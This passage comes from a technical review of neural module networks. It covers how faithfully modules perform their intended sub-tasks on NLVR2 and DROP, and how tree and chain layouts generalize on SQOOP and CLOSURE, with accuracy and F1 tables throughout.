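Here $s_1,\dots,s_N$ are the passages that the module should select, and $p_j$ is the probability it gives to word $j$. Lower scores are better. If a paragraph mentions three field goals, a `find[field goal]` that gives each a third of the probability scores 3.3 with natural logarithms, the best possible value for three passages. One that puts 98% on the longest field goal and 1% on each of the others scores 9.2. The best possible value depends on the number of passages, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing networks on the same questions.

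### When the counting module does the work of `find`

Every NLVR2 program contains `count`, because the network treats even "there is a dog" as a claim that the count is at least one. Subramanian and colleagues compared three versions of `count`.

Layer-count, which resembles the counting module of Hu and colleagues, multiplies each box's features $v_i$ by its probability $p_i$, adds the results, and passes the sum through a small neural network. Sum-count has no weights and just adds the probabilities. Graph-count, which comes from earlier work on counting objects in photographs, has fewer than 300 weights. It learns to ignore boxes with low probabilities and to merge overlapping ones, but it does not receive the visual features.

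Layer-count can return the right number even when `find` fails, because it also uses the boxes' features. Suppose `find[people]` gives all 36 boxes in a photograph a probability of 1. Layer-count then receives $\sum_i v_i$. If one number in $v_i$ is high for people and low for everything else, the module can estimate the number of people from the sum. LXMERT has already combined the boxes with the sentence, so its features could also indicate which objects the sentence is about. When the answer is right, the loss is small, so `find` gets hardly any signal to change. In one of the paper's examples, "there are three people", most of the probabilities from `find` were meaningless, yet Layer-count returned three.

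Sum-count would return 36 for the same map, so the error would force `find` to change. But this signal is still weak, because any of the 7,140 ways to choose three boxes out of 36 gives a total of three, and only training on many different images can rule out the wrong ones. Sum-count also counts a dog twice if two boxes around it have high probabilities, and it counts twenty boxes at 5% each as one object.

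| Network | Accuracy | Overall F1 | `find` | `filter` | `with-relation` | `relocate` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, no modules | 71.7% | – | – | – | – | – |
| Layer-count | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Graph-count, words without context | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
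| Graph-count, pre-training | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Graph-count, both | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Ceiling | – | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

The most flexible NMN was the most accurate but the least faithful. Replacing Layer-count with Graph-count lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points and raised the overall F1 from 0.11 to 0.28.

The size of these differences depends on how one averages. The table gives the mean F1 over examples. Pooling the boxes from all examples still gives 0.11 for the Layer-count network, compared with 0.38 for the combined network and a ceiling of 0.77. Only 6.9% of the pooled boxes that the Layer-count network marked were correct. Averaging over single uses of a module instead gives 0.39 for the Layer-count network and 0.55 for the combined one, a much smaller gap. Subramanian and colleagues also tried a version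 that does not penalize a marked box for overlapping the right object too little, which gave 0.25 and 0.62. The Layer-count network came last and the combined one first every time, so the ranking of these two seems solid, but a statement like "the modules are 11% faithful" would mean very little.

### Words that carry their context

LXMERT computes each word's vector from the whole sentence, so the vector for "car" in "red car" can lead `find[car]` to mark only red cars.

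Subramanian and colleagues prevented this by removing the other words before LXMERT computed the module's input. For the sentence "the llamas in both images are eating", `find[llamas]` marked none of the llamas when given the usual vectors, presumably because it was searching for llamas that were eating, and these were not. With the other words removed, it marked the llamas correctly.

On average, removing the context raised the F1 of `find` from 0.31 to 0.38 but lowered accuracy from 69.6% to 67.3%. The F1 gain came entirely from recall, which rose from 0.39 to 0.51 over all the modules, while precision fell from 0.37 to 0.29. Modules without context evidently missed fewer objects but marked more wrong ones. The `relocate` module became worse without context.

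*Learning to Compositionally Reason over Natural Language* (Gupta, 2021), a doctoral thesis by one of the study's authors, gives the numbers for the earlier example "All the dogs are black", in which `find[dogs]` missed a dog that wasn't black. The basic network's two counts were 1.6 and 1.4, and it gave the correct answer, "false", a probability of only 57%. The improved network's counts were 2 and 0.9, and it gave "false" a probability of 98%. Both networks' answers count as correct when measuring accuracy.

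### Training `find` and `filter` on labelled boxes

A more direct remedy is to train the modules on their correct outputs. NLVR2 has no such labels, so Subramanian and colleagues took them from GQA, another dataset of questions about photographs. They used only questions about whether something exists, such as "Are there any red cars?", because these need only the `find` and `filter` modules. Human annotators had marked where the objects are in the photographs. A proposed box was a positive example if its overlap with a correct box exceeded 0.75 and a negative one if the overlap was below 0.25. They trained the network to answer the questions and classify the boxes at the same time, then trained it on NLVR2 using only the answers.

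This raised the overall F1 from 0.28 to 0.36 without loss of accuracy. Combining it with the removal of context gave the best F1, 0.47, with an accuracy of 68.7%. The improvement in F1 over the Layer-count network is statistically significant (p < 0.001 in a permutation test). `with-relation` also improved, from 0.37 to 0.47, although it had no labels of its own, probably because its inputs were better.

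Even so, `find` scored only 0.52 against a ceiling of 0.89. Nothing in the later training on NLVR2 required the modules to keep the behaviour they had learned on GQA. Subramanian and colleagues did not report scores from before that stage, so it is unclear how much the modules lost during it and how much they had never learned.

### Missing modules and shortcuts around modules in text

A module can also learn to do a sub-task meant for another module if the designer leaves a step out of the program. For example, `find-max-num(find[touchdown])` should return the longest touchdown. If the program is just `find[touchdown]`, the `find` module has to pick out the longest touchdown by itself to get the answer right.

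A module that can do everything causes the opposite problem. Subramanian and colleagues added `extract-answer`, which predicts an answer directly from BERT's features. It helps with questions that the other modules cannot handle, but the other modules learn nothing from questions where the network uses it. Training also adapts BERT's weights to do the reasoning internally.

| Text network | Answer F1 | Faithfulness score (lower is better) | `find` | `filter` |
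|---|---|---|---|---|
| No program supervision, with `extract-answer` | 63.5 | 9.5 | 13.3 | 9.5 |
| No program supervision, without `extract-answer` | 60.8 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 7.3 |
| Program supervision | 65.3 | 11.2 | 13.7 | 16.9 |
| Program supervision, no sorting or comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 | 9.6 | 11.1 |
| Program supervision and module-output supervision | 65.7 | 6.5 | 7.6 | 10.7 |

Removing `extract-answer` improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but reduced answer F1 by 2.7 points. Answer F1 measures the word overlap between the predicted and correct answers.

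Module-output supervision had no such drawback. The network was trained on the answers and on the numbers and dates that `find-num` and `find-date` should return, which were identified with simple rules. The score improved from 11.2 to 6.5 (lower is better). `find` and `filter` also improved, although the rules did not label outputs for these two modules.

The result for the missing sorting modules is harder to interpret. Subramanian and colleagues write that without them faithfulness "deteriorates significantly to 8.4". But 8.4 is better than the 11.2 of the network with program supervision alone, and worse only than the 6.5 of the network with module-output supervision. The claim therefore makes sense only if the network without sorting modules also had module-output supervision. The published table doesn't show whether it did, and it lists a score for the minimum and maximum modules in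 the row for the network that supposedly lacks them. The 8.4 is therefore weak evidence that other modules take on the sub-tasks of missing ones. The paper also gives one example, in which `find[touchdown run]` missed a 2-yard touchdown run in the network without sorting modules.

*Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2021) provided better evidence a year later that `find` can do the sorting, from a network that had all its sorting modules. On questions about the longest or shortest field goal, `find[field goal]` often selected only the longest or shortest one, which left `find-max-num` with one candidate. This gives the right answer, but the same `find` also has to list all the field goals when a question asks how many there were.

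They penalized the network for giving different `find` outputs to questions that look for the same thing in the same paragraph, without telling it which output was correct. In one experiment with only minimum, maximum and counting questions, they varied which types of question they tied together:

| Question types tied together | F1 on minimum and maximum | F1 on counting | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
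| none | 82.1 | 36.2 | 110.4 |
| maximum and minimum | 85.5 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| maximum and counting | 81.4 | 43.0 | 99.2 |
| all three | 85.4 | 58.8 | 25.9 |

Tying maximum questions to counting questions hardly helped, because `find` could satisfy the penalty by always returning the longest field goal. This shortcut no longer worked when all three question types were tied together, since the longest field goal is the wrong answer to a question about the shortest. This matches the earlier counts of module functions, where sharing a module among questions helped only if the questions ruled out different mistakes.

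On a larger set of DROP questions, Gupta and colleagues improved the overall faithfulness score from 46.3 to 13.0 (lower is better) and answer F1 from 70.3 to 73.5. They used the 2020 annotations but evidently aggregated the overall score differently, because it is higher than any single module's score. The 46.3 is therefore not comparable with the 11.2 in the earlier study.

### Do faithful modules generalize better?

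If modules perform their sub-tasks, they should also work in programs absent from the training data. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on NLVR2 in three ways. They trained on programs with up to seven modules and tested on longer ones, trained on programs with at most one `filter` and tested on those with two or more, and trained on programs that never combined `filter` with `with-relation` and tested on those that did. They compared the networks with Layer-count, Sum-count, and the best combination. The more faithful networks did not generalize better, and the Layer-count network tended to do best.

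A likely reason is that this network doesn't depend much on its program. If `count` can compute the answer from LXMERT features that encode the whole sentence, an unfamiliar arrangement of modules makes little difference. The network can therefore be accurate on new programs without using its modules as intended, so accuracy on such tests is limited evidence about what the modules do.

On DROP, the result was the opposite. The training questions required maximum and greater-than operations, and the test questions required minimum and less-than. With gold programs, supervising module outputs raised answer F1 from 32.3 to 78.3. Gupta and colleagues later described behaviour that would explain this kind of failure. If `find[field goal]` has learned to return the longest field goal, `find-max-num` works in training, but `find-min-num` also returns the longest when it is substituted.

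Gupta concludes in the thesis that modules generalize better to new programs when they have learned their intended reasoning. This is plausible, but the experiment changed the supervision as well as the modules' faithfulness. Labels for numbers and dates might directly help with minimum questions, regardless of their effect on the rest of the network.

The paired questions supply no correct outputs, so they give some independent support. Gupta and colleagues withheld certain program templates from training and tested on them with gold programs. Tying the questions together raised answer F1 from 42.1 to 54.7 on complex arithmetic, and from 59.7 to 71.5 on programs that look for a maximum or minimum after a `filter`. The test sets were small, though.

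### Rare objects and the role of bias

Faithfulness also varied with the object. The average F1 was 0.71 for `find[dogs]`, whose object is common in NLVR2, but 0.29 for barbells, 0.22 for rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 for safety pins. A module has fewer chances to learn from its mistakes on rare objects, but these objects may also be harder for the detector and LXMERT to recognize, and some are small. Small size probably explains much of the poor result for `relocate`. Its correct boxes, around things like tongues and spots, covered 7% of the image on average, compared with 19% for `find`. Annotators also had difficulty drawing boxes around water, grass and ground, so low scores for these may reflect the annotations more than the modules.

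These results don't isolate the effect of correlational bias. Subramanian and colleagues did not add correlations to NLVR2 or compare networks trained on biased and balanced versions of it. The causes they identified, a counting module with access to visual features and word vectors that contain their context, could make modules unfaithful even on perfectly balanced data. NLVR2 surely contains correlations, as any large set of photographs does, but how much they contributed to the unfaithfulness is unknown.

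The annotated examples came from the development set, which resembles the training data and probably shares its correlations. So the study may underestimate how often modules depend on the wrong features.

### Scoring the steps of newer systems

Most recent modular systems for visual reasoning call pretrained models instead of training their modules together on answers. This makes it less likely that one module will do another's work, but the intermediate results can still be wrong.

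In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) scored intermediate results and answers separately. In their system, VLC, a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text) identifies the objects in an image, and a logical circuit then applies a given rule exactly. The table gives the results for images with seven objects, before and after fine-tuning the vision-language model to recognize objects in images with only three objects.

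| Task | Recognition, before | Answers, before | Recognition, after | Answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers | 52.1% | 52.1% | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| XOR of seven binary digits | 48.8% | 60.3% | 74.9% | 83.8% |
| Do all objects of the same shape have the same colour? | 62.4% | 92.2% | 85.8% | 97.4% |

The rule is always right, so the difference between recognition accuracy and answer accuracy depends on how often recognition errors leave the answer unchanged. A misread digit nearly always changes a sum. With XOR, two misread digits cancel out. In the last task, one pair of squares in different colours makes the answer "no", whatever the other five objects are. Recognition and answer accuracy are identical for addition, which suggests that recognition counts as correct only if every object in the image is right. If so, about 30 of the 92 percentage points of answer accuracy in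 the last task came from images in which the model misidentified at least one object.

Here, training directly on the intermediate results generalized quite well to larger images. In the last task, recognition rose by 23 percentage points on images with more objects than any in training. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model on the answers alone, and it reached 99.97% with three objects but only 57.8% with seven.

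Perception also causes most of the errors in VisProg, a system that writes a program for each question and runs it with pretrained vision models. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) inspected 100 examples each from GQA, NLVR2 and Open Images by hand and found very few faulty programs. For "Is there either a laptop or a chair that is made of plastic?", the program correctly split the question in two, but the vision model gave "no" a probability of 0.69 when asked about the plastic laptop, so the final answer was wrong.

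Annotating intermediate results by hand is slow, so others have tried to automate it. *Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program* (Gao, Liu et al., 2025) labels each step of a generated program by whether the code runs, whether its logic passes tests, and whether other models agree with the vision model's output. The labels were 83% similar to manual ones. The third label is the closest to module-wise faithfulness, and it seems to be the hardest to predict. On a test set of 5,509 steps, GPT-4o agreed with it 56.8% of the time, and the best model Gao and colleagues trained for the purpose reached only 58.9%. Agreement between models is a poor substitute for human annotation if the models share a bias.

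Many current models have no modules and instead write out their reasoning step by step. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) points out that these models can also reach a correct answer through steps that don't match the image. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) uses GPT-4o to judge whether the visual parts of a reasoning chain support the answer and whether they are enough on their own to answer the question.

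Later modules in an NMN receive the heat map or box probabilities as input, whereas a step that a vision-language model writes about the image may have no influence on its answer. Rahman (2026), in *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models*, therefore checks the steps against the image and also changes the visual evidence to see whether the model's behaviour changes. The link Rahman reports between faithful steps and generalization agrees with the DROP results but not with those on NLVR2.

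## Tests on questions that combine known words in new ways

Most researchers have tested whole networks on new combinations of familiar words rather than annotating module outputs. Bahdanau and colleagues built the SQOOP dataset for this purpose, with a setting for how strongly words in the training questions were correlated. Three modules connected as a tree answered nearly all the new questions correctly even at the strongest correlation, but the same modules connected in a row did little better than guessing.

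### How SQOOP controls the correlation between words

Each SQOOP image is 64 by 64 pixels and shows five letters or digits at random positions. A question asks whether one object is left of, right of, above or below another, for example "Is there an A left of a B?" The model receives this as the three words A, LEFT_OF and B. With 36 objects, 4 relations and no questions that pair an object with itself, there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions. The answer is yes or no, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

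A model has to locate both objects and compare their positions, because checking which objects are present does not help. Even when the answer is "no", the image contains an A and a B, an A to the left of some other object, and some other object to the left of a B.

For each left-hand object, the training questions use only $k$ randomly chosen right-hand objects, each with all four relations. This gives $144k$ training questions, and the test uses all the others. At $k=1$, a model trains on 144 questions and is tested on the other 4,896. Each left-hand object A then appears with only one right-hand object B in training, so a model can infer B from A alone. At $k=2$, there are two candidates for B, and at $k=35$, the control condition, every pair occurs in training. All the training sets have about a million examples, so a lower $k$ means more images per question.

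Because partners are chosen at random, some objects may never appear on the right-hand side in training. On average, this happens to about 13 of the 36 objects at $k=1$, about 5 at $k=2$, and less than one at $k=4$. The hardest version, $k=1$, therefore also tests whether a model can handle a known word in a new position.

### Two kinds of module and three layouts

Each NMN has an image encoder, three modules and a classifier. Module 1 receives the left-hand word, module 2 the right-hand word and module 3 the relation. Unlike the NLVR2 networks of Subramanian and colleagues, these NMNs have no language encoder that could mix information between the words.

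Bahdanau and colleagues tried two kinds of module, each with two inputs $s^0$ and $s^1$. The Find module computes

$$f_{\text{Find}}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_1*(\gamma\odot\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2*[s^0;s^1]+b_2))+b_1\big),$$

where $*$ is convolution, $[s^0;s^1]$ joins the two inputs, and $\gamma$ is a vector for the word. The convolution weights are the same for every word, which only determines how much the module amplifies each feature. This Find differs from the one in Hu and colleagues' model because it outputs a feature tensor instead of a heat map.

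The Residual module, adapted from Johnson and colleagues' execution engine, computes

$$\tilde s=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_3*[s^0;s^1]+b_3),$$

$$f_{\text{Residual}}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tilde s+W_1*\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2*\tilde s+b_2)+b_1\big).$$

Here every word has its own weights and biases. Both kinds use the same parameters for a word whether it comes on the left or the right.

The three layouts differ in what each module receives:

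| Layout | Module 1 (left-hand word) | Module 2 (right-hand word) | Module 3 (relation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | image features | output of module 1 | output of module 2 |
| Chain with shortcuts | image features | output of module 1 and image features | output of module 2 and image features |
| Tree | image features | image features | outputs of modules 1 and 2 |

### Trees generalize and chains do not

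The tree made almost no errors at $k=1$ with either kind of module. The chain was barely better than chance at $k=1$ and still failed badly at $k=18$, where about half of all pairs occur in training. The chain can represent the task, since it had little difficulty at $k=35$. Bahdanau and colleagues compared the test answers of five chains trained at $k=1$ and found very little agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.05, where 0 means chance). Their answers to new questions were close to random, so the chains had evidently not learned a common wrong rule.

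The chain with shortcuts did much better than the plain chain and about as well as the models without modules. Of those models, MAC averaged 13.7% errors at $k=1$ and FiLM 34.7%. MAC's results varied widely between runs. Its error rate was only about 0.5% in 3 out of 15 runs, whereas every FiLM run was near 30% or worse. Making MAC larger may help. With 256 hidden units instead of 128, its average error was 4.6%, but the standard deviation over five runs was 5.1 points.

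The layout matters so much because the tree gives the module for B the image and the word B, but neither the word A nor the output of the module for A. Its output therefore cannot depend on which object B is paired with. If it has learned to locate B from questions like "B above F", it can also locate B in "A left of B". Module 3 then has to compare two positions, which it can do regardless of which objects are there. Bahdanau and colleagues designed the tree with this division of labour in mind.

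In a chain, module 1 has to pass on everything the later modules need, but it isn't given the question's right-hand object, so it would have to preserve the positions of all the objects to handle new pairs. Training at $k=1$ doesn't require this. If A is always paired with B, module 1 can keep the positions of A and B and discard the rest. A test question about A and C then fails because the position of C is lost. This would also explain why shortcuts help, since they let module 2 look for C directly in the image.

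The tree makes the intended solution possible but does not enforce it. At $k=1$, the module for A could output the positions of both A and B, and module 3 could ignore module 2. The network would then answer every training question correctly, but it would answer a question about A and C as if it were about A and B. The near-perfect test accuracy shows that training did not produce this wrong solution in this case, even though the biased questions allowed it.

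### Learning the layout

A person chose the tree because it suits the task. To see whether training could make this choice, Bahdanau and colleagues gave a network both the tree and the chain and let it learn the probability of each. The network's answer is a weighted average:

$$p(\text{yes})=p(\text{tree})\,p(\text{yes}\mid\text{tree})+p(\text{chain})\,p(\text{yes}\mid\text{chain})$$

The layout is thus represented by a single learned number, $p(\text{tree})$. The table gives the test error for three starting values of $p(\text{tree})$, with its value after 200,000 training steps in brackets. Each entry is the mean of five runs.

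| Module | $k$ | Start at 0.1 | Start at 0.5 | Start at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 1 | 31.9% (0.08) | 1.6% (0.56) | 0.2% (0.96) |
| Residual | 18 | 4.0% (0.59) | 0.2% (0.99) | 0.1% (1.00) |
| Find | 1 | 47.5% (0.00) | 0.8% (0.94) | 0.4% (1.00) |
| Find | 18 | 5.1% (0.02) | 0.2% (1.00) | 0.1% (1.00) |

Networks that started with a high probability of the tree layout kept it, while at $k=1$ those that started with a probability of 0.1 ended up with the chain. Training does little to correct a bad start at $k=1$, presumably because both layouts can fit the training questions. More complex questions allow so many layouts that the right one would usually start with a probability far below 0.1, as Bahdanau and colleagues point out.

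The Residual network that started at 0.5 with $k=1$ had an error rate of only 1.64%, even though it never converged on one layout. In an appendix, Bahdanau and colleagues tested the two layouts of these networks separately. The tree was right about 99% of the time and the chain about 60%, so their average usually gave the tree's answer.

If the tree is certain of the right answer and the chain is certain of the wrong one, the network still gives the right answer a probability of 0.56, so it answers correctly. But such a low probability raises the test loss. If this happened on 40% of the questions and both layouts were certain of the right answer on the rest, the average loss would be $0.4\times(-\ln 0.56)\approx0.23$. The measured loss was 0.27, compared with 0.03 for the networks that started at 0.9.

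At $k=18$, the Find networks that converged to the chain layout had an error rate of only 5.1%, although networks with a fixed chain layout failed badly on the same data. This result also remains puzzling.

### Learning which word each module receives

In another experiment, Bahdanau and colleagues fixed the tree but let the Find network learn how to distribute the words among its modules. Each module received a weighted average of the three word vectors, with weights that sum to 1, $\gamma_m=\sum_i\alpha_{m,i}\,e(q_i)$. All SQOOP questions have the same form, so the network needed only nine weights, three for each module.

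| Model | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=18$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with learned word weights | 27.2% errors | 2.8% | 0.16% |
| MAC | 13.7% | 9.2% | 0.53% |

At $k=2$, nine of the ten NMN runs with learned weights were almost perfect, and one had a 26% error rate. Only one of ten MAC runs got below 1% error. So a second partner for each object was usually enough for the NMN but not for MAC.

To measure how well the words were separated, they defined an attention-quality score:

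$$\kappa=\min_{w\in\{X,Y\}}\ \max_{m\in\{1,2\}}\frac{\alpha_{m,w}}{1-\alpha_{m,R}}$$

$X$ and $Y$ are the object words and $R$ is the relation. Dividing by $1-\alpha_{m,R}$ removes the effect of the relation word's weight. Suppose module 1 gives weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 to $X$, $Y$ and $R$, and module 2 gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The highest score for $X$ is $0.6/0.7=0.86$ and the highest for $Y$ is $0.4/0.6=0.67$, so $\kappa=0.67$. $\kappa$ is 1 if each module puts all its object-word weight on a different object word, and 0 if both modules give the same object word zero weight. If both modules weight the two object words equally, $\kappa$ is 0.5.

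At $k=1$, low error went together with high $\kappa$. At $k=2$, many networks generalized well with a $\kappa$ of only about 0.6, not far above the value for an even mixture. At $k=1$, mixing A and B does no harm in training because the two words always appear together and the mixture identifies the pair, but a mixture of A and C is unfamiliar at test time. When each word has more partners, the network has to handle more mixtures during training.

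MAC also distributes attention over the words, and its successful runs at $k=1$ likewise had a $\kappa$ close to 1. But when Bahdanau and colleagues fixed the attention so that half of MAC's steps used $X$ and the other half used $Y$, MAC did worse than in the successful runs. Separating the words therefore seems necessary at $k=1$ but not sufficient, at least for MAC. $\kappa$ measures only what the modules receive, and a module that receives just the word A may still mark the wrong object.

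### CLOSURE: known relations in new programs

SQOOP changes the words but keeps the layout the same. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) tested new layouts using a gap in CLEVR. CLEVR has spatial relations, such as "left of the cube", and matching relations, such as "the same size as the cube". An earlier workshop version of *CLOSURE* notes that a matching relation occurs only in programs with no branches and no other relation. CLEVR's questions can chain up to three spatial relations or use them in both branches of a program.

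CLOSURE has seven tests of 3,600 questions each that combine known words in new ways. It uses the same images and vocabulary as CLEVR. For example, one question asks how many objects are either cubes or cylinders that are the same size as a red object. CLEVR has questions with "or" and questions about matching sizes, but no question that combines the two.

The table gives the accuracy of models trained only on CLEVR. Tensor-NMN is Johnson and colleagues' execution engine, and Vector-NMN is a new design described below. "Gold" means the network received the correct programs, and "predicted" means a recurrent network translated the questions into programs.

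| What the question combines | FiLM | MAC | Tensor-NMN, gold | Vector-NMN, gold | Vector-NMN, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching an object described by its position | 93.4% | 99.0% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 97.2% |
| Position relative to a matched object | 62.0% | 76.8% | 79.3% | 98.7% | 97.3% |
| Comparison and matching | 66.2% | 65.3% | 90.7% | 98.5% | 95.3% |
| Comparison, matching and position | 65.8% | 66.2% | 91.2% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
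| "Or" and matching | 34.4% | 75.2% | 44.8% | 91.5% | 64.9% |
| "Or", matching and position | 35.2% | 70.4% | 47.9% | 88.6% | 47.4% |
| "And", matching and position | 41.4% | 63.7% | 64.9% | 86.3% | 32.5% |
| Mean | 56.9% | 73.8% | 73.8% | 94.4% | 75.6% |

Tensor-NMN scored between 93% and 99% on the CLEVR questions most similar to those in CLOSURE. On CLOSURE it averaged 73.8%, the same as MAC, which received no programs. Since Tensor-NMN had the correct programs, its modules or its classifier must have caused the errors.

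This seems to contradict the SQOOP results, where a tree of very similar modules generalized almost perfectly. Bahdanau and colleagues leave the discrepancy as an open question. One difference is that every SQOOP question uses the same layout, so module 3 always receives its inputs from the same two positions. CLOSURE puts a module's output into parts of programs where it never appeared in training.

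The pattern of errors fits this explanation. In six of the tests, the result of a matching relation passes to a comparison, an "or", an "and" or a spatial relation, which never happens in CLEVR. Tensor-NMN lost accuracy on all six. In the remaining test, everything that follows the matching relation is familiar, and Tensor-NMN's accuracy was 98.1%. But FiLM and MAC also did well on this test, so it may just be easier.

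### Passing a vector instead of a tensor

Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that Tensor-NMN's modules passed each other too much information. In Vector-NMN, a module's output is a single vector. The basic version computes

$$\tilde h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(U_1*(\gamma_1\odot h_x\oplus\beta_1)\big),$$

$$\tilde h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(U_2*(\gamma_2\odot\tilde h_1\oplus\beta_2)+h_x\big),$$

$$h=\mathrm{maxpool}(\tilde h_2).$$

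$h_x$ stands for the image features, and $\oplus$ adds a number to each feature map. As in FiLM, the vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ scale and shift the features. A small network computes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ from the module's name and the vectors that the preceding modules produced. The last step keeps the highest value of each feature across the image. All modules share the convolution weights $U_1$ and $U_2$, and each has direct access to the image.

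The two designs were equally accurate on CLEVR, at about 98%. With gold programs, Vector-NMN was as accurate on most CLOSURE tests as on similar CLEVR questions. The clearest exception was the "and" test, where its accuracy fell from 98.1% to 86.3%.

The design changes several things at once, so Bahdanau and colleagues tested some of the changes separately. Giving every Tensor-NMN module access to the image was not enough. A version that also shared weights and used FiLM's scaling, but kept the tensor outputs, was not enough either. This suggests that reducing the output to a vector matters most, probably because it leaves less room for information that only the usual next module can interpret.

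A disadvantage of vector outputs is that they have no positions to display as a heat map. They may also discard too much information. Vani, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA*, found that Vector-NMN did very poorly on a new split of the SHAPES dataset, and suspected that this task needs detailed spatial information from the intermediate modules.

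### When the network also has to predict new programs

With predicted programs, Vector-NMN's mean accuracy on CLOSURE fell from 94.4% to 75.6%. The modules were the same, so wrong programs caused the drop of roughly 19 points. NS-VQA, a system that turns the image into a list of objects and executes the program exactly, reached only 77.2% for the same reason.

After Bahdanau and colleagues added 36 questions from each test to the training data, without their programs, Vector-NMN matched its accuracy on similar CLEVR questions in six of the seven tests. On the "and" test it reached only 40.8%, while MAC reached 93.0%. The correct program had such a low probability that the network never sampled it, so reinforcement learning could not make it more likely.

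Vani and colleagues tried to make the predicted programs more regular with iterated learning, an idea from research on how languages evolve. From time to time, a new program generator replaces the old one and trains briefly on the old one's programs. Regular patterns are easier to learn quickly, so they are more likely to be passed on. On the SHAPES split, which tests five question templates that are absent from training, this raised accuracy from 60.5% to 85.8% with 20 gold programs, and from 69.2% to 97.1% with 135.

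The gains on CLOSURE were less consistent. With 100 gold programs, iterated learning raised Vector-NMN's accuracy from 66.0% to 87.3% on comparisons with matching and from 36.7% to 56.3% on "or" with matching, but lowered it from 40.0% to 33.5% on the "and" test. The standard deviations on the "or" and "and" tests were around 20 points after iterated learning, so the decline may be due to chance.

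### Later challenges to the advantage of modules

D'Amario and colleagues reran SQOOP, including a version with two objects per image, and tree NMNs again generalized better than MAC and FiLM. They caution that the models are not directly comparable, because the NMNs receive the best layout. This objection applies to most comparisons that favour NMNs. The experiments with learned layouts and word weights suggest that much of the advantage at $k=1$ comes from this extra information.

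*Latent Compositional Representations Improve Systematic Generalization in Grounded Question Answering* (Bogin, Subramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that a model can generalize well without gold programs. It introduced Grounded Latent Trees, a model that learns its own tree for each question. For every phrase, the model computes which objects the phrase refers to, using only the words in that phrase and the results for its shorter parts. The model reached 96.1% on CLOSURE, slightly above Vector-NMN with gold programs. It received no programs, but its object detector was trained on labelled objects from 5,000 CLEVR images.

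Bogin and colleagues also found that one CLOSURE template is ambiguous. One question is about a sphere to the left of "the cyan object that is the same size as purple cube", and either the sphere or the cyan object could be the one that matches the cube in size. In CLOSURE, only the second reading counts as correct. Bogin and colleagues therefore accepted either reading, provided the model used it consistently, and reran MAC and FiLM under the same rule.

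Like earlier models, transformers without modules do worse on questions that combine known words in new ways. In *Transformer Module Networks for Systematic Generalization in Visual Question Answering*, Yamada, D'Amario and colleagues (2022) trained a standard transformer that scored 97.4% on CLEVR but 57.4% on CLOSURE. Building the network from small transformer modules, arranged by the gold program, improved the CLOSURE result by more than 30%. Yamada and colleagues attribute the improvement to both the composition of the modules and their specialization for particular sub-tasks.

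In the most recent work on SQOOP, *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026) tested SyncNet, whose modules each process part of the image and exchange messages without a program. Its accuracy was still lower at $k=1$ (72.9%) than at $k=4$ (96.3%), though at $k=1$ it beat the next best model in their comparison by 5.1 points. They did not test an NMN or MAC. MAC's error rate of 13.7% in the original study is equivalent to 86.3% accuracy, which is higher than SyncNet's 72.9%.

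### What correct answers reveal about the modules

High accuracy on new combinations is good evidence against some kinds of failure. For example, if the module for A in a SQOOP tree worked only together with B, the network would fail on most new pairs. The tree also has no language encoder, and its module 3 has no direct access to the image, so it has fewer ways to bypass a module than the NLVR2 networks, where the counting module could perform the sub-task meant for `find`.

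But the tree could answer every SQOOP question correctly even if modules 1 and 2 located nothing. Module 1 could pass on the features of the whole image together with a code for the word A, and module 2 could pass on a code for B. Module 3 would then find both objects and compare them. A feature tensor can hold this information. The network would also generalize to new pairs if module 3 had learned to use any two codes, so accuracy can't be used to tell this solution from the intended one.

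Researchers could check whether module 1 only locates A by training a simple classifier to predict the positions of all five objects from the module's output. If it does, the classifier should fail for the other four. SQOOP's generator sets every position, so the test needs no human annotation. Bahdanau and colleagues examined the layout probabilities and the word weights but did not report such a test of the modules' outputs.

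An experiment by Bogin and colleagues shows that accuracy can depend very little on which module performs which operation. Their model has separate modules for the intersection and union of two sets of objects, and a general visual module. When they removed the intersection and union modules, the visual module took over both operations. Accuracy changed from 99.1% to 98.9% on CLEVR and from 96.1% to 91.8% on CLOSURE, with a standard deviation of about 10 points in the latter case. Accuracy on CLOSURE fell clearly only when the visual module had to do everything. It was then 83.8%, while accuracy on CLEVR stayed at 99.0%.

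Besides measuring accuracy, Willems and colleagues intervened on trained SyncNet models by exchanging the image regions that the modules had received. Accuracy at $k=1$ fell by 23.2 points, to chance, so the modules were not interchangeable. Willems and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show what any of the modules computes.

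## Tests on new combinations of colour, shape and size

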